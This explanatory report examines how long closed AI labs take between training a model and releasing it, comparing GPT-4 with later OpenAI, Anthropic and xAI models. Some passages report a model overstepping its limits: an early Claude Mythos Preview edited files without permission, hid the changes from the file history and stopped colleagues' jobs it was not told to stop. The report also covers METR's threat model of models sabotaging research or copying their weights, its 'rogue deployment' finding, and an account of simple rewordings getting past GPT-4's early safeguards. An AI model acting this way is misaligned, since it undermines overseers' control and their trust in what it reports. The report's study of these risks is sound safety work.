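# The time between training and release at closed AI labs since GPT-4

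## What counts as the time between training and release?

After training a large AI model, companies adjust it, test it, and often use it internally before releasing it to customers. The pre-release interval is the time from a named stage of a model's training to its public release. The idea that this interval has shrunk comes mostly from comparing GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and launched in March 2023, with several models from 2024 to 2026 that reportedly went from training to release in weeks.

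This report mainly covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and includes Google DeepMind and xAI where dates exist. These labs are closed, meaning they offer their leading models as a service and keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private. Outsiders see the launch but almost nothing before it, and "finished training" can refer to several different days.

### The stages of a model's life

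Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. In this stage, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. A lab may make several released models from the same base.

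All training after pre-training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples; in reinforcement learning, they reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Developers typically alternate between these techniques and tests until they are satisfied with the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a lot of testing happens during training rather than after it.

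While developing a model, engineers save checkpoints, which are versions of it frozen at one moment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced that April, calls them "snapshots". (A system card is the report a lab publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.) Some versions have no safeguards, so that researchers can measure what the model can do when it refuses nothing. The checkpoint that testers attack, the one that employees use and the one that customers eventually get may all be different.

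Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) points out that it can be a stage on the way to release or a permanent state. It can also begin before training ends. According to Anthropic's account, which Pistillo quotes, staff received several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use "throughout late-stage training".

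Testing continues throughout these stages. It includes automated evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail or behave harmfully. Outside organisations do some of the testing. The lab then releases the model, either to selected customers or partners (a limited release) or to any paying customer or member of the public (a general release). In practice the stages overlap, which is why the choice of starting point matters so much.

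### Four starting points and two end points

Measuring from the end of pretraining shows the full time a lab takes to turn a base model into a product, but it is misleading when the lab reuses a base model. A lab might release the fourth product made from one base a year after pretraining ended, even though it spent only a few weeks on that product. The year would then measure the age of the base rather than any delay.

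The first internal deployment is a better starting point for measuring how long a company had a working model that the public did not. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the system card announcing the model's limited release is dated 7 April, 42 days later. But the released model was not the same as the one staff first received, because Anthropic changed the training at several points in between, partly in response to what the early versions did.

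A third possibility is the day outside testers receive their first checkpoint. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects such dates from public documents. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. METR's evaluation took three of those weeks. The access window, meaning the days during which an outside evaluator can test a model, can therefore differ from the time between first access and launch, and public documents leave unclear whether METR could still use GPT-5 on the last day before launch. The compilation is AI-drafted and spot-checked, so it is useful for finding dates but not for settling disputes about them. miclchen also warns that the checkpoints testers see may differ meaningfully from the released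 models.

Last, the interval can be measured from the final checkpoint, the exact version that customers will use. This nearly always gives the shortest interval. It shows how long anyone could have tested the released version, but gives little indication of how long the lab had a capable model.

The end of the interval also needs defining, because a lab may release a model to some users before others, or never release it generally. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", so the two possible end points are close together. Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, so that model has no interval to general release. The start of its limited release is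 also unclear, since some outside pilot users had early versions before the announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one set of weights released in two forms on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is for vetted users.

The invented timeline in the table shows how much this can matter. Suppose a lab builds a model called M, gives it to a few partners on 10 October and opens it to everyone on 7 November.

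| Starting point (invented example) | Date | To limited release, 10 October | To general release, 7 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ends | 10 March | 7 months | almost 8 months |
| Staff begin to use a checkpoint for real work | 1 August | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Outside testers receive their first checkpoint | 19 September | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| The lab saves the final checkpoint | 6 October | 4 days | 32 days |

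All eight figures are correct for the same model. If a rival lab followed the same calendar, a journalist who learned the first lab's pretraining date and the second lab's final-checkpoint date would compare seven months with four days and report a fiftyfold difference in speed. Changing the end point alone can be similarly misleading. For M, measuring to general release instead of limited release turns four days into a month.

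Release cadence, the time between a company's successive launches, differs from the time between training and release because a lab can work on several models at once. A company that launches a model every month may have spent seven months on each.

### Why a short interval and a long one both cause concern

A short interval is a worry because it leaves less time to find faults. Anthropic says it held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours before letting staff use it in coding tools, while a team ran roughly a dozen sets of checks. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use went ahead. Monitoring revealed the most concerning behaviour only after internal use began. Anthropic lists one case in which an early version edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the file history, and another in which it shut down colleagues' running jobs along with the one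 it had been told to stop.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the checks fell short. Rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of transcripts, and automated tests are poor at imitating the very long working sessions in which the trouble occurred. A one-day deadline also led the team to focus on the most blatant failures. One day is an extreme case, and the test came before internal use rather than release, but at least the point about rare behaviour applies to any brief test at either stage.

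A long interval may be safer, but only if the danger begins at launch. *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment*, an essay by Lawrence Chan that METR published in January 2025, disputes that premise. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the person at risk is mainly the buyer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, and employees may secretly misuse the model. The model itself may pursue unintended goals, and so sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers, possibly even during training. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent any of these.

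METR added that a company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing a model from the public, and end the risks of internal use by telling its staff to stop using the model, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the weights exist and security is weak. It therefore asked labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, to secure the weights, and to disclose how they manage risks from models they have not announced. It still considered testing before release probably necessary, though not sufficient. It also granted that secrecy has some value, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have not heard of.

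When METR made this argument, the part about models with unintended goals rested largely on what future systems might do. The incidents with Mythos Preview partly support it, because a model in internal use did real but limited damage inside a lab. Anthropic interprets the incidents as reckless attempts to finish a task rather than the pursuit of a hidden aim, which is less serious than what METR feared. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved a check to before internal use, as METR wanted. Anthropic intends to repeat its test at that point for future models, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

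The weeks of internal use that exposed Anthropic to Mythos Preview's mistakes also let it find them and correct the training. Because internal deployment both creates risk and tests the model, the number of weeks alone does not show whether a long interval is good or bad. That depends largely on who can examine the model during that time.

Outsiders mostly do not learn about models that labs use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that a public launch produces user reports, press coverage and independent research, whereas internal deployment produces none of these. Regulators cannot find out independently which internal systems exist. The main exception so far is a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report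 (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals rather than to precede each launch. Participation was voluntary, however, and any company could have left without public notice or redacted non-public information about itself.

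Labs may also keep models internal for longer in future, at least those that can automate AI research. Stix and colleagues argue that a lab with such models has a strong commercial reason to keep the best of them to itself. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question thought labs would keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release, though this is a small sample.

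### Which dates the labs publish

Launch dates are public, but records of the other dates are incomplete. The date of 24 February 2026 for the start of internal use is unusually exact. In a passage that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic wrote only that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before launch. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra gives no date for the start of internal use. Dates for outside testing come from system cards and the testers' reports.

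Labs often publish a knowledge cutoff, the point at which a model's training data stop, but training can continue after that date. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, so some training must have taken place in June or later, within about three months of release. The cutoff does not show whether the June data were used in pretraining. If they were, pretraining ended at most three months before release, but if they were added at a later stage, it could have ended well before June.

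Labs have a reason to be vague. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details about internal models can alert competitors to a new pretraining run long before its product appears. They also say that neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what a company must tell the public about internal deployments. SB 53 requires large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code asks for a description of how a model has been used.

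The evidence for when pretraining ended is often a leak or a passing remark by an executive. A leaker may have seen a training run that never became the released model. An executive who mentions that a model "finished training" some months ago may mean pretraining, which ended on 10 March for the invented model M, or post-training, which ended on 6 October.

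## Why did GPT-4 take more than six months to reach the public?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that the company had been testing and improving the model since it "finished training" in August 2022, but doesn't give the day. GPT-4 launched on 14 March 2023, which was 225 days (about 7.4 months) later if training ended on 1 August and 195 days (about 6.4 months) later if it ended on 31 August.

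OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on the model and its launch plan "since early August". If that work began only after training ended, the gap between training and release was close to 225 days. But OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints, so the work could have begun during training, which may have ended as late as the end of August.

OpenAI also doesn't specify whether pretraining or fine-tuning ended in August. *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...* (Kahn, 2023) reports a launch-day interview with Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team. Lowe said that the company spent about six months after pretraining on fine-tuning GPT-4 to make it safer and easier to use. Pretraining therefore almost certainly ended in August 2022, so the 195 to 225 days include all the work of turning the base model into a product.

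GPT-4's training data stopped in September 2021, eighteen months before launch. Estimating the time between training and release from that cutoff alone could have given more than double the actual figure.

### Six months or eight?

OpenAI has given two figures for how long it worked on GPT-4's safety before launch. *GPT 4*, a reference page on the website LifeArchitect, quotes an early text of OpenAI's paper: "we spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". In the current system card, OpenAI changed this to "six months" and added a footnote that some safety work started earlier, "such as safety testing of earlier checkpoints". A republished copy of OpenAI's full technical report also has the six-month figure and the footnote.

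OpenAI made the change quickly, since the blogger thezvi already quotes the sentence with "six months" in *AI #4*, written the week after launch. OpenAI kept editing the card after that. The current version mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that came out later in 2023, so anyone who cites the card today is citing a different text from the one published on launch day.

Neither figure exactly matches the time between the end of training and the launch. Eight months before the launch was 14 July 2022, when GPT-4 was still in training. Six months before it was 14 September, at least two weeks after training had ended. LifeArchitect's page counts the eight months as August to March, which works only if both of those months count in full. More likely, the first figure included safety tests on checkpoints from before the end of pretraining, and OpenAI then decided to count only the later work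 and put the rest in the footnote. The first figure could also have been a mistake, as Lowe was already speaking of six months on launch day.

Whichever number is right, it covers ordinary product development as well as safety testing, because OpenAI's description of the six months also includes "iteration", meaning repeated changes to the model.

### What OpenAI did between August and March

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It engaged more than 50, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. In each round, the experts looked for failures and OpenAI added safeguards, then the experts tested the changed model in the next round. OpenAI acknowledges that the group leaned towards highly educated people from English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected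 which risks they looked for.

OpenAI found that these experts had trouble using the raw base model to bring out the behaviour they were looking for, so it analysed two tuned versions instead. GPT-4-early had enough fine-tuning to follow instructions but very few safeguards. GPT-4-launch was the version for the public. Most of OpenAI's work on the model itself between August and March went into turning the base model into GPT-4-launch.

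OpenAI tuned GPT-4 in several steps. Human trainers first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to push GPT-4 towards answers that scored well. The result was still brittle, so OpenAI added a separate signal for refusals. It gave GPT-4 a written rubric and had it classify answers, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. OpenAI rewarded the model under training for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe.

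Some of the training prompts for this stage came from the red-teamers' work, so with this method OpenAI could not have finished tuning the model before they began testing. Staff had also built automatic evaluations to compare checkpoints as training went on.

OpenAI used two other sources of training data to reduce false statements. It trained the reward model on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue and on comparisons that it collected from labellers. For errors about a text that the user had supplied, it had GPT-4 write an answer, list anything it had made up, rewrite the answer without those parts and check the new version, up to five times. OpenAI then used the pairs of bad and corrected answers as training data.

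OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Those figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the months after August. A better indication comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which accuracy rose from 30% for an earlier version of GPT-4 to around 60%.

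The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test that attracted the most attention, on whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested the model on tasks that could be part of this, such as planning a phishing attack, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

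This was weaker evidence about the launched model than it sounds, because ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version. OpenAI says the final version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and both improvements are relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI accepted that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge this risk in the launched model. thezvi was glad that the test took place, as practice for more dangerous models, but objected to checking a model's capabilities, improving them and releasing the result without a second check. ARC called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons", in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

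On 10 March 2023, four days before launch, OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests on a version it called GPT-4-launch. It had tested several similar versions in the run-up to that date, so GPT-4's testing lasted more than four days. GPT-4-launch itself may also have existed for some time by then. But four days is the only interval between a test of GPT-4-launch and its release that OpenAI's documents support, and it is as short as any interval people now cite as evidence of haste.

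### Did OpenAI hold back a finished model?

OpenAI may have had a finished model in August and kept it from the public for safety reasons, or it may have had an unfinished product and run safety tests while completing it. If it held back a finished GPT-4, a shorter wait for later models suggests that labs have become less cautious. If it was still building the product, a shorter wait may only mean that labs now build faster.

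OpenAI's own account gives some support to the idea that it delayed GPT-4 deliberately. It says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration partly because it was worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies, lower safety standards and spread bad norms.

The model was also very capable before most of the tuning. In the technical report, OpenAI attributes GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining, and on average the base model did as well on multiple-choice questions as the version trained on human feedback. Customers who tried an early version thought it remarkable. One of them, Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark makes video advertisements with AI, describes his tests in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded two weeks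 after launch. He replayed old consultations with a doctor, a dentist and an immigration lawyer, and the model's advice matched the professionals'. The best language model OpenAI was selling at the time of this early testing, text-davinci-002, was much weaker. OpenAI could probably have found buyers for GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, despite its faults.

Still, most of the evidence suggests that the product was unfinished. Lowe described the six months as fine-tuning, which was partly meant to make the model easier to use and, to that extent, had little to do with holding anything back. Even specialists found the base model awkward to use. The launch version could handle longer texts than the versions ARC had tested, so OpenAI was still improving the model's abilities as well as restraining it.

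The most useful clue is Lowe's statement to Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT users helped to refine GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, in late November 2022, so the version of GPT-4 that contained this feedback can't have existed before then. OpenAI could have held the launch version back for at most three and a half months, minus the time it took to collect the feedback and train on it. The model that the public got in March therefore can't have been ready since August, though OpenAI may have had an earlier version that it could have sold and chose not to.

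Labenz's November 2023 account of the testing programme, which 80,000 Hours republished in a podcast interview, is consistent with this. He had access for two months and saw perhaps three or four versions. The first would help with any request, however harmful. When he asked whether OpenAI would release it like that, staff told him that it was "definitely not the final form" and that there was no established timeline. They would not say what level of control the model had to reach before launch. A later version, which OpenAI called the "Safety" edition, was supposed to refuse harmful requests. It refused the most direct ones, but very simple changes of wording got past it, and at first OpenAI's staff could not reproduce the failures he reported.

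He also thought that the red team was small, that few of its members were very active, and that OpenAI gave them little guidance. He took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. OpenAI then removed him from the programme for discussing the model with outsiders.

This account is one person's memory of a short period. Labenz gave it a year later, having left on bad terms, and he warns that he may have distorted parts of it by retelling them. His view became more favourable when ChatGPT came out. He tried his old test prompts on it, found its safeguards far better than those of the Safety edition, and concluded that he had seen "a slice in time" very early in the work. But he didn't withdraw all his criticism. One request for help with fraud, which he had reported during the programme, still worked on GPT-4 at launch and for months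 afterwards.

If Labenz is right about the autumn versions, OpenAI did not yet have a model with the safeguards it wanted, whatever its reasons for wanting them. That makes it harder to separate a safety delay from an unfinished product, because much of the unfinished work was safety training. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the company went ahead because it judged its safeguards, usage rules and monitoring good enough. "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" he said. On this account, safety helped set the launch date because OpenAI needed time to train the model to the standard of behaviour it wanted, not because it held back a finished model.

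OpenAI also had two reasons to be cautious and wait longer, but it launched anyway. First, it had not let ARC test the final version, although it admitted that a reliable verdict depended on this. Second, it had asked expert forecasters, chosen for their record in competitions, how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the race between companies. They predicted that either a further six months' delay or a quieter launch would reduce acceleration. OpenAI said recent experience had shown the limits of a quieter launch when a new capability is easy for people to use, but it gave no reason for rejecting the delay. thezvi credited the company for asking the forecasters but mocked how it responded to their predictions.

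OpenAI's statement that it had been testing and improving the model since August doesn't show whether six or seven months was ample or whether another six would have achieved much, because it would have been equally true if the launch had come in January or the following August. The date on which OpenAI's staff first considered a version fit to sell would settle this, but the company has not published it. The documents suggest that the wait consisted mainly of tuning, with testing alongside it and as part of it. OpenAI may also have deliberately paused for some weeks near the end, but the documents don't show that it did.

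### When did the public first get GPT-4?

The length of the wait depends on which release is counted. The general release came on 14 March, when OpenAI opened GPT-4 to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its paid service. But people had been using GPT-4 without knowing it since February, when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot to users. Lizka, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noted when GPT-4 launched that Bing had now been confirmed to run on it. Counting to the Bing release instead shortens the wait by two to six weeks.

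Bing is an imperfect end point because Microsoft may have used a differently tuned version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI launched. In its first weeks, the chatbot scolded and argued with some users. This is weak evidence that at least one version of GPT-4 was not ready even in February, although the way Microsoft set it up may have caused the problem.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that GPT-4 had an earlier test on users in India, which would make ordinary people's first exposure to the model earlier too. A test on some users in one country is not a general release, but it is arguably the relevant event for someone who wants to know when a model could first affect the public.

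Selected customers had the model much earlier. Waymark heard in late August 2022 that OpenAI would offer a preview of its next model, and Labenz got access through that preview as a customer before he joined the red team. The model then had a code name and could handle only text. His two months ended before ChatGPT's release in late November, so they must have begun by about the end of September. Access for selected customers is a limited release, even if OpenAI's main purpose was to collect feedback. By that measure, GPT-4 was released less than two months after pretraining ended, and possibly only a few weeks after.

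| Start | End | Interval | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining, August 2022 | Customer preview, by about the end of September 2022 | Under 2 months | OpenAI for the start; Labenz's recollection for the end |
| End of pretraining, August 2022 | Bing chatbot, February 2023 | 154 to 211 days | OpenAI for the start; month of Bing's launch for the end |
| End of pretraining, August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days | OpenAI, which gives only the month for the start |
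| Internal adversarial test of the launch version, 10 March 2023 | General release, 14 March 2023 | 4 days | OpenAI |

GPT-4 could interpret images as well as text, but subscribers could use only text when they got access on 14 March. Kahn reports that OpenAI was offering image input only through Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired vision.

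## How long did later models take, and is the comparison with GPT-4 fair?

Some later models were released sooner after training than GPT-4, but the usual comparison, seven months for GPT-4 and one month now, overstates the change. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of pretraining. The one-month figure is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, and runs from when staff heard that pretraining had ended, which may have been weeks or months after it did. Many other short intervals start at a later stage, such as the day an outside tester received a first checkpoint.

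The table gives the intervals for later models that have a usable starting date. Where the evidence identifies only the month, the range covers every day in it, and "early" means its first ten days. For comparison, GPT-4 took 195 to 225 days from the end of pretraining to general release.

| Model | Start point | End point | Days | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Outside red-teamers get their first checkpoint, early March 2024 | General release of text and image features, 13 May 2024 | 64 to 73 | Good, but the red-teamers were testing voice |
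| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, late January to late April 2024 | General release, 20 June 2024 | 52 to 143 | Fair: chief executive's remark, stage unclear |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Same training dates | General release, 22 October 2024 | 176 to 267 | Weak: he probably meant the first version |
| GPT-4.5 | End of pretraining, September 2024 | General release as a "research preview", 27 February 2025 | 150 to 179 | Fair: press reports with anonymous sources |
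| o3 | Public demonstration, 20 December 2024 | General release, 16 April 2025 | 117 | Good, but a demonstration is not a training stage |
| Grok 3 | End of pretraining, early January 2025 | General release, 18 February 2025 | 39 to 48 | Fair: company statements only |
| GPT-5 | METR gets its first checkpoint, 10 July 2025 | General release, 7 August 2025 | 28 | Good, though other testers may have started earlier |
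| GPT-5.5 | Staff hear that pretraining has ended, 24 March 2026 | General release, 23 April 2026 | 30 | Fair for the announcement, weak for the end of pretraining |
| GPT-5.5 | The testing organisation SecureBio begins work, 2 April 2026 | General release, 23 April 2026 | 21 | Good, though other testers may have started earlier |

Gemini is not included here because we have no start date for its training. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in November 2024, describes a forthcoming Gemini model that fell short of Google's expectations, but it gives no dates for the model's training.

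### GPT-4.5 and Grok 3

xAI launched Grok 3 nine days before OpenAI launched GPT-4.5. Both were new base models, and there is direct evidence of when pretraining ended for each.

OpenAI's staff called GPT-4.5 "Orion", as Fortune (2025) reported when it came out. The Verge had written the previous October that researchers held a happy hour in September to celebrate finishing the model's training. OODA Loop's *OpenAI plans to release its next big AI model by December* (2024) reproduces the passage. The Bloomberg report adds that "an initial round of training" ended in September and that months of post-training followed. The researchers were therefore almost certainly celebrating the end of pretraining, which makes the interval from then to release 150 to 179 days.

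The Verge was less reliable on the launch, which it expected by December. In *OpenAI Says It Won't Release a Model Called Orion This Year*, Boet quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial, which proved accurate. But the quoted statement didn't dispute the September date, and Bloomberg's account agrees with that date. The Verge and Bloomberg may have spoken to the same people, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two separate confirmations.

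GPT-4.5 seems to have taken this long partly because it disappointed its developers. NDTV reports that in late summer 2024 it did badly on coding questions it had not been trained on, and that in November OpenAI still didn't consider it good enough to release. OpenAI (2025) launched it as a "research preview". Fortune noted that it cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and that the company had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers. But customers could pay for it from the first day, so 27 February counts as a general release.

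The evidence for Grok 3 comes from Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes his post on X that "pretraining is now complete". He posted this about 45 days before the launch, which was live-streamed on X (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks*, 2025). Junge's summary of the launch, *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, also puts the end of pretraining in early January, so Musk seems to have announced it within days. Nobody outside xAI has confirmed the date, but the two statements agree.

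Grok 3 was late despite the short interval. xAI had meant to release it in 2024, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI's Grok 3*, and had already missed that target when pretraining ended. The model was also unfinished at launch, and Junge notes that xAI was still improving it daily. OpenAI spent most of the autumn and winter of 2022 tuning GPT-4 before releasing it, whereas xAI did some of the similar work on Grok 3 after launch. Part of the difference between 45 days and seven months may therefore come from how finished each company wanted its product to be at release.

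### GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, releasing its text and image features first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to snapshots of the model from early March to late June. They kept testing for over a month after the launch because they were mainly testing its voice output. The model produced audio in all four phases of red-teaming.

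The interval of 64 to 73 days therefore runs from the start of testing for one feature, the voice mode, to the release of others. On 8 August, the date of the system card and 151 to 160 days after red-teaming began, the voice mode was still in what OpenAI called a "limited alpha" rather than general release. The shorter interval does show how long some outsiders had had a version of GPT-4o before its launch in May, because one neural network handles text, images and sound, and the red-teamers' first checkpoint was an early form of the model that launched. It doesn't show how long OpenAI took to release the voice mode they were testing.

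The GPT-4o system card gives no date for the end of pretraining, but OpenAI used pretraining data up to October 2023. Pretraining can't have ended before then, so at most 225 days passed between its end and the launch in May 2024. The maximum for GPT-4 happens to be the same. The real figure for GPT-4o is probably much lower, but the data cutoff alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had become faster.

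OpenAI showed o3 to the public on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. A company can demonstrate a model at any point once it has something impressive, so OpenAI may have trained o3 further before the April release. But it had some capable version for at least 117 days, in the middle of the period when intervals between training and release had supposedly shrunk to weeks.

For GPT-5, the only usable starting point is the date METR received its first checkpoint, four weeks before launch. That date doesn't show when OpenAI finished pretraining or which base model it used.

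### Did GPT-5.5 take only thirty days?

The thirty-day figure comes from a memo that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* summarises The Information's report on the memo. Altman wrote that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud, and that he expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks".

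OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reports that paying ChatGPT subscribers got it on Thursday 23 April. Outside developers waited until the next morning while OpenAI added safeguards against its use for hacking, so using their date would lengthen the interval by only one day.

The start is much less certain. According to The Information's report, which Parekh quotes in *AI*, Altman told staff in a memo on a Tuesday, which was 24 March, that the company "has finished" pretraining. It could have finished the day before or two months earlier. Thirty days is therefore the minimum, if the report of the memo is accurate.

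Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI training and hardware on the forum LessWrong, objects that the training under way in March was probably reinforcement learning, and that pretraining had ended earlier. Kim reports in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told his staff that GPT-5.5 had been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) maintain in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that OpenAI used its large cluster of these chips only for post-training. At an event on 11 March, Altman said that OpenAI was using its data centre in Abilene, Texas, to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. If he meant GPT-5.5, and if the work at Abilene was reinforcement learning, pretraining had ended by 11 March, at least 43 days before the release.

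Each of those steps could be wrong. Altman didn't name the model, and Kan and colleagues don't explain how they know what the cluster was being used for. Nesov's objection is still compatible with the memo, because reinforcement learning could have been running for weeks when Altman told all staff that pretraining was complete.

A commenter in *GPT5.5 released*, a LessWrong discussion from the time of the launch, doubts the thirty days for a different reason, which is that OpenAI would have had to rush post-training and evaluation to an unprecedented degree. The commenter thinks it more likely that pretraining ended somewhat earlier and OpenAI rushed the evaluation to a more ordinary degree. This is a sensible guess about one model, but it can't help settle whether intervals have become shorter, because rejecting a short interval on the grounds that earlier ones were longer assumes that they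 haven't. Thirty days also looks less extraordinary next to Grok 3's 39 to 48, although xAI was still changing that model every day when it released it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is better evidence. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, tested two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, starting nine days after the memo, and both differed only "slightly" from the released model. Even if SecureBio didn't receive the second checkpoint until the last day, OpenAI had a nearly final model within sixteen days of the memo. If pretraining had only just ended when the memo went out, OpenAI would have had at most sixteen days to teach a new and larger base model to follow instructions, reason at length, write code, use a computer and refuse dangerous requests. That may be possible, particularly if OpenAI could transfer skills from an existing model, but the dates are easier to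 explain if pretraining ended earlier.

Other reports of early use support this. Kan and colleagues wrote on 24 April that they had been testing GPT-5.5 for "the past few weeks", and Axios reported that some Nvidia employees had used it for several weeks. OpenAI said that nearly 200 partners tried the model before release. A company can't usually give a model to that many partners until most of the post-training is done.

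It seems unlikely that GPT-5.5 took as long as the lowest figure for GPT-4, 195 days. OpenAI would have had to finish pretraining by 10 October 2025, and Altman would have been describing it to his staff as recent progress at least five and a half months later. Some outside observers do think that pretraining may have ended at some point in 2025. If it ended on the last day of that year, the interval was 113 days. A range of one to four months covers the more plausible dates, though the lower end would require remarkably quick post-training.

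### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: two months or nine?

Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one on 20 June 2024 and an improved one on 22 October. The only evidence about their training is a sentence in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive: "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted at the time that this detail was new.

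Amodei published the essay on 29 January 2025. Nine to twelve months before that is 29 January to 29 April 2024. Counting from each end of this period to each release gives four results:

| | Training ended 29 January 2024 | Training ended 29 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 20 June 2024 | 143 days | 52 days |
| Second version, 22 October 2024 | 267 days | 176 days |

The result is anything from just under two months to almost nine, and so either much shorter than GPT-4's interval or longer.

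Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4. Fifteen months after March 2023 is June 2024, so he means the first version there. But he also says that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's model in many tests, and the Sonnet on sale in January 2025 was the second version. He may have thought of both as one model. The 15-month figure is stronger evidence because it points to a specific date, so 52 to 143 days is the better estimate.

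Amodei's "9-12 months ago" could also mean that training started twelve months before the essay and finished nine months before it, rather than that it finished sometime in that range. In that case training ended in late April, and the first version came out about 52 days later. He also doesn't say whether he counts post-training as part of training. If he does, the 52 days began at a later stage than GPT-4's interval, and the time from the end of pretraining to release was longer than 52 days.

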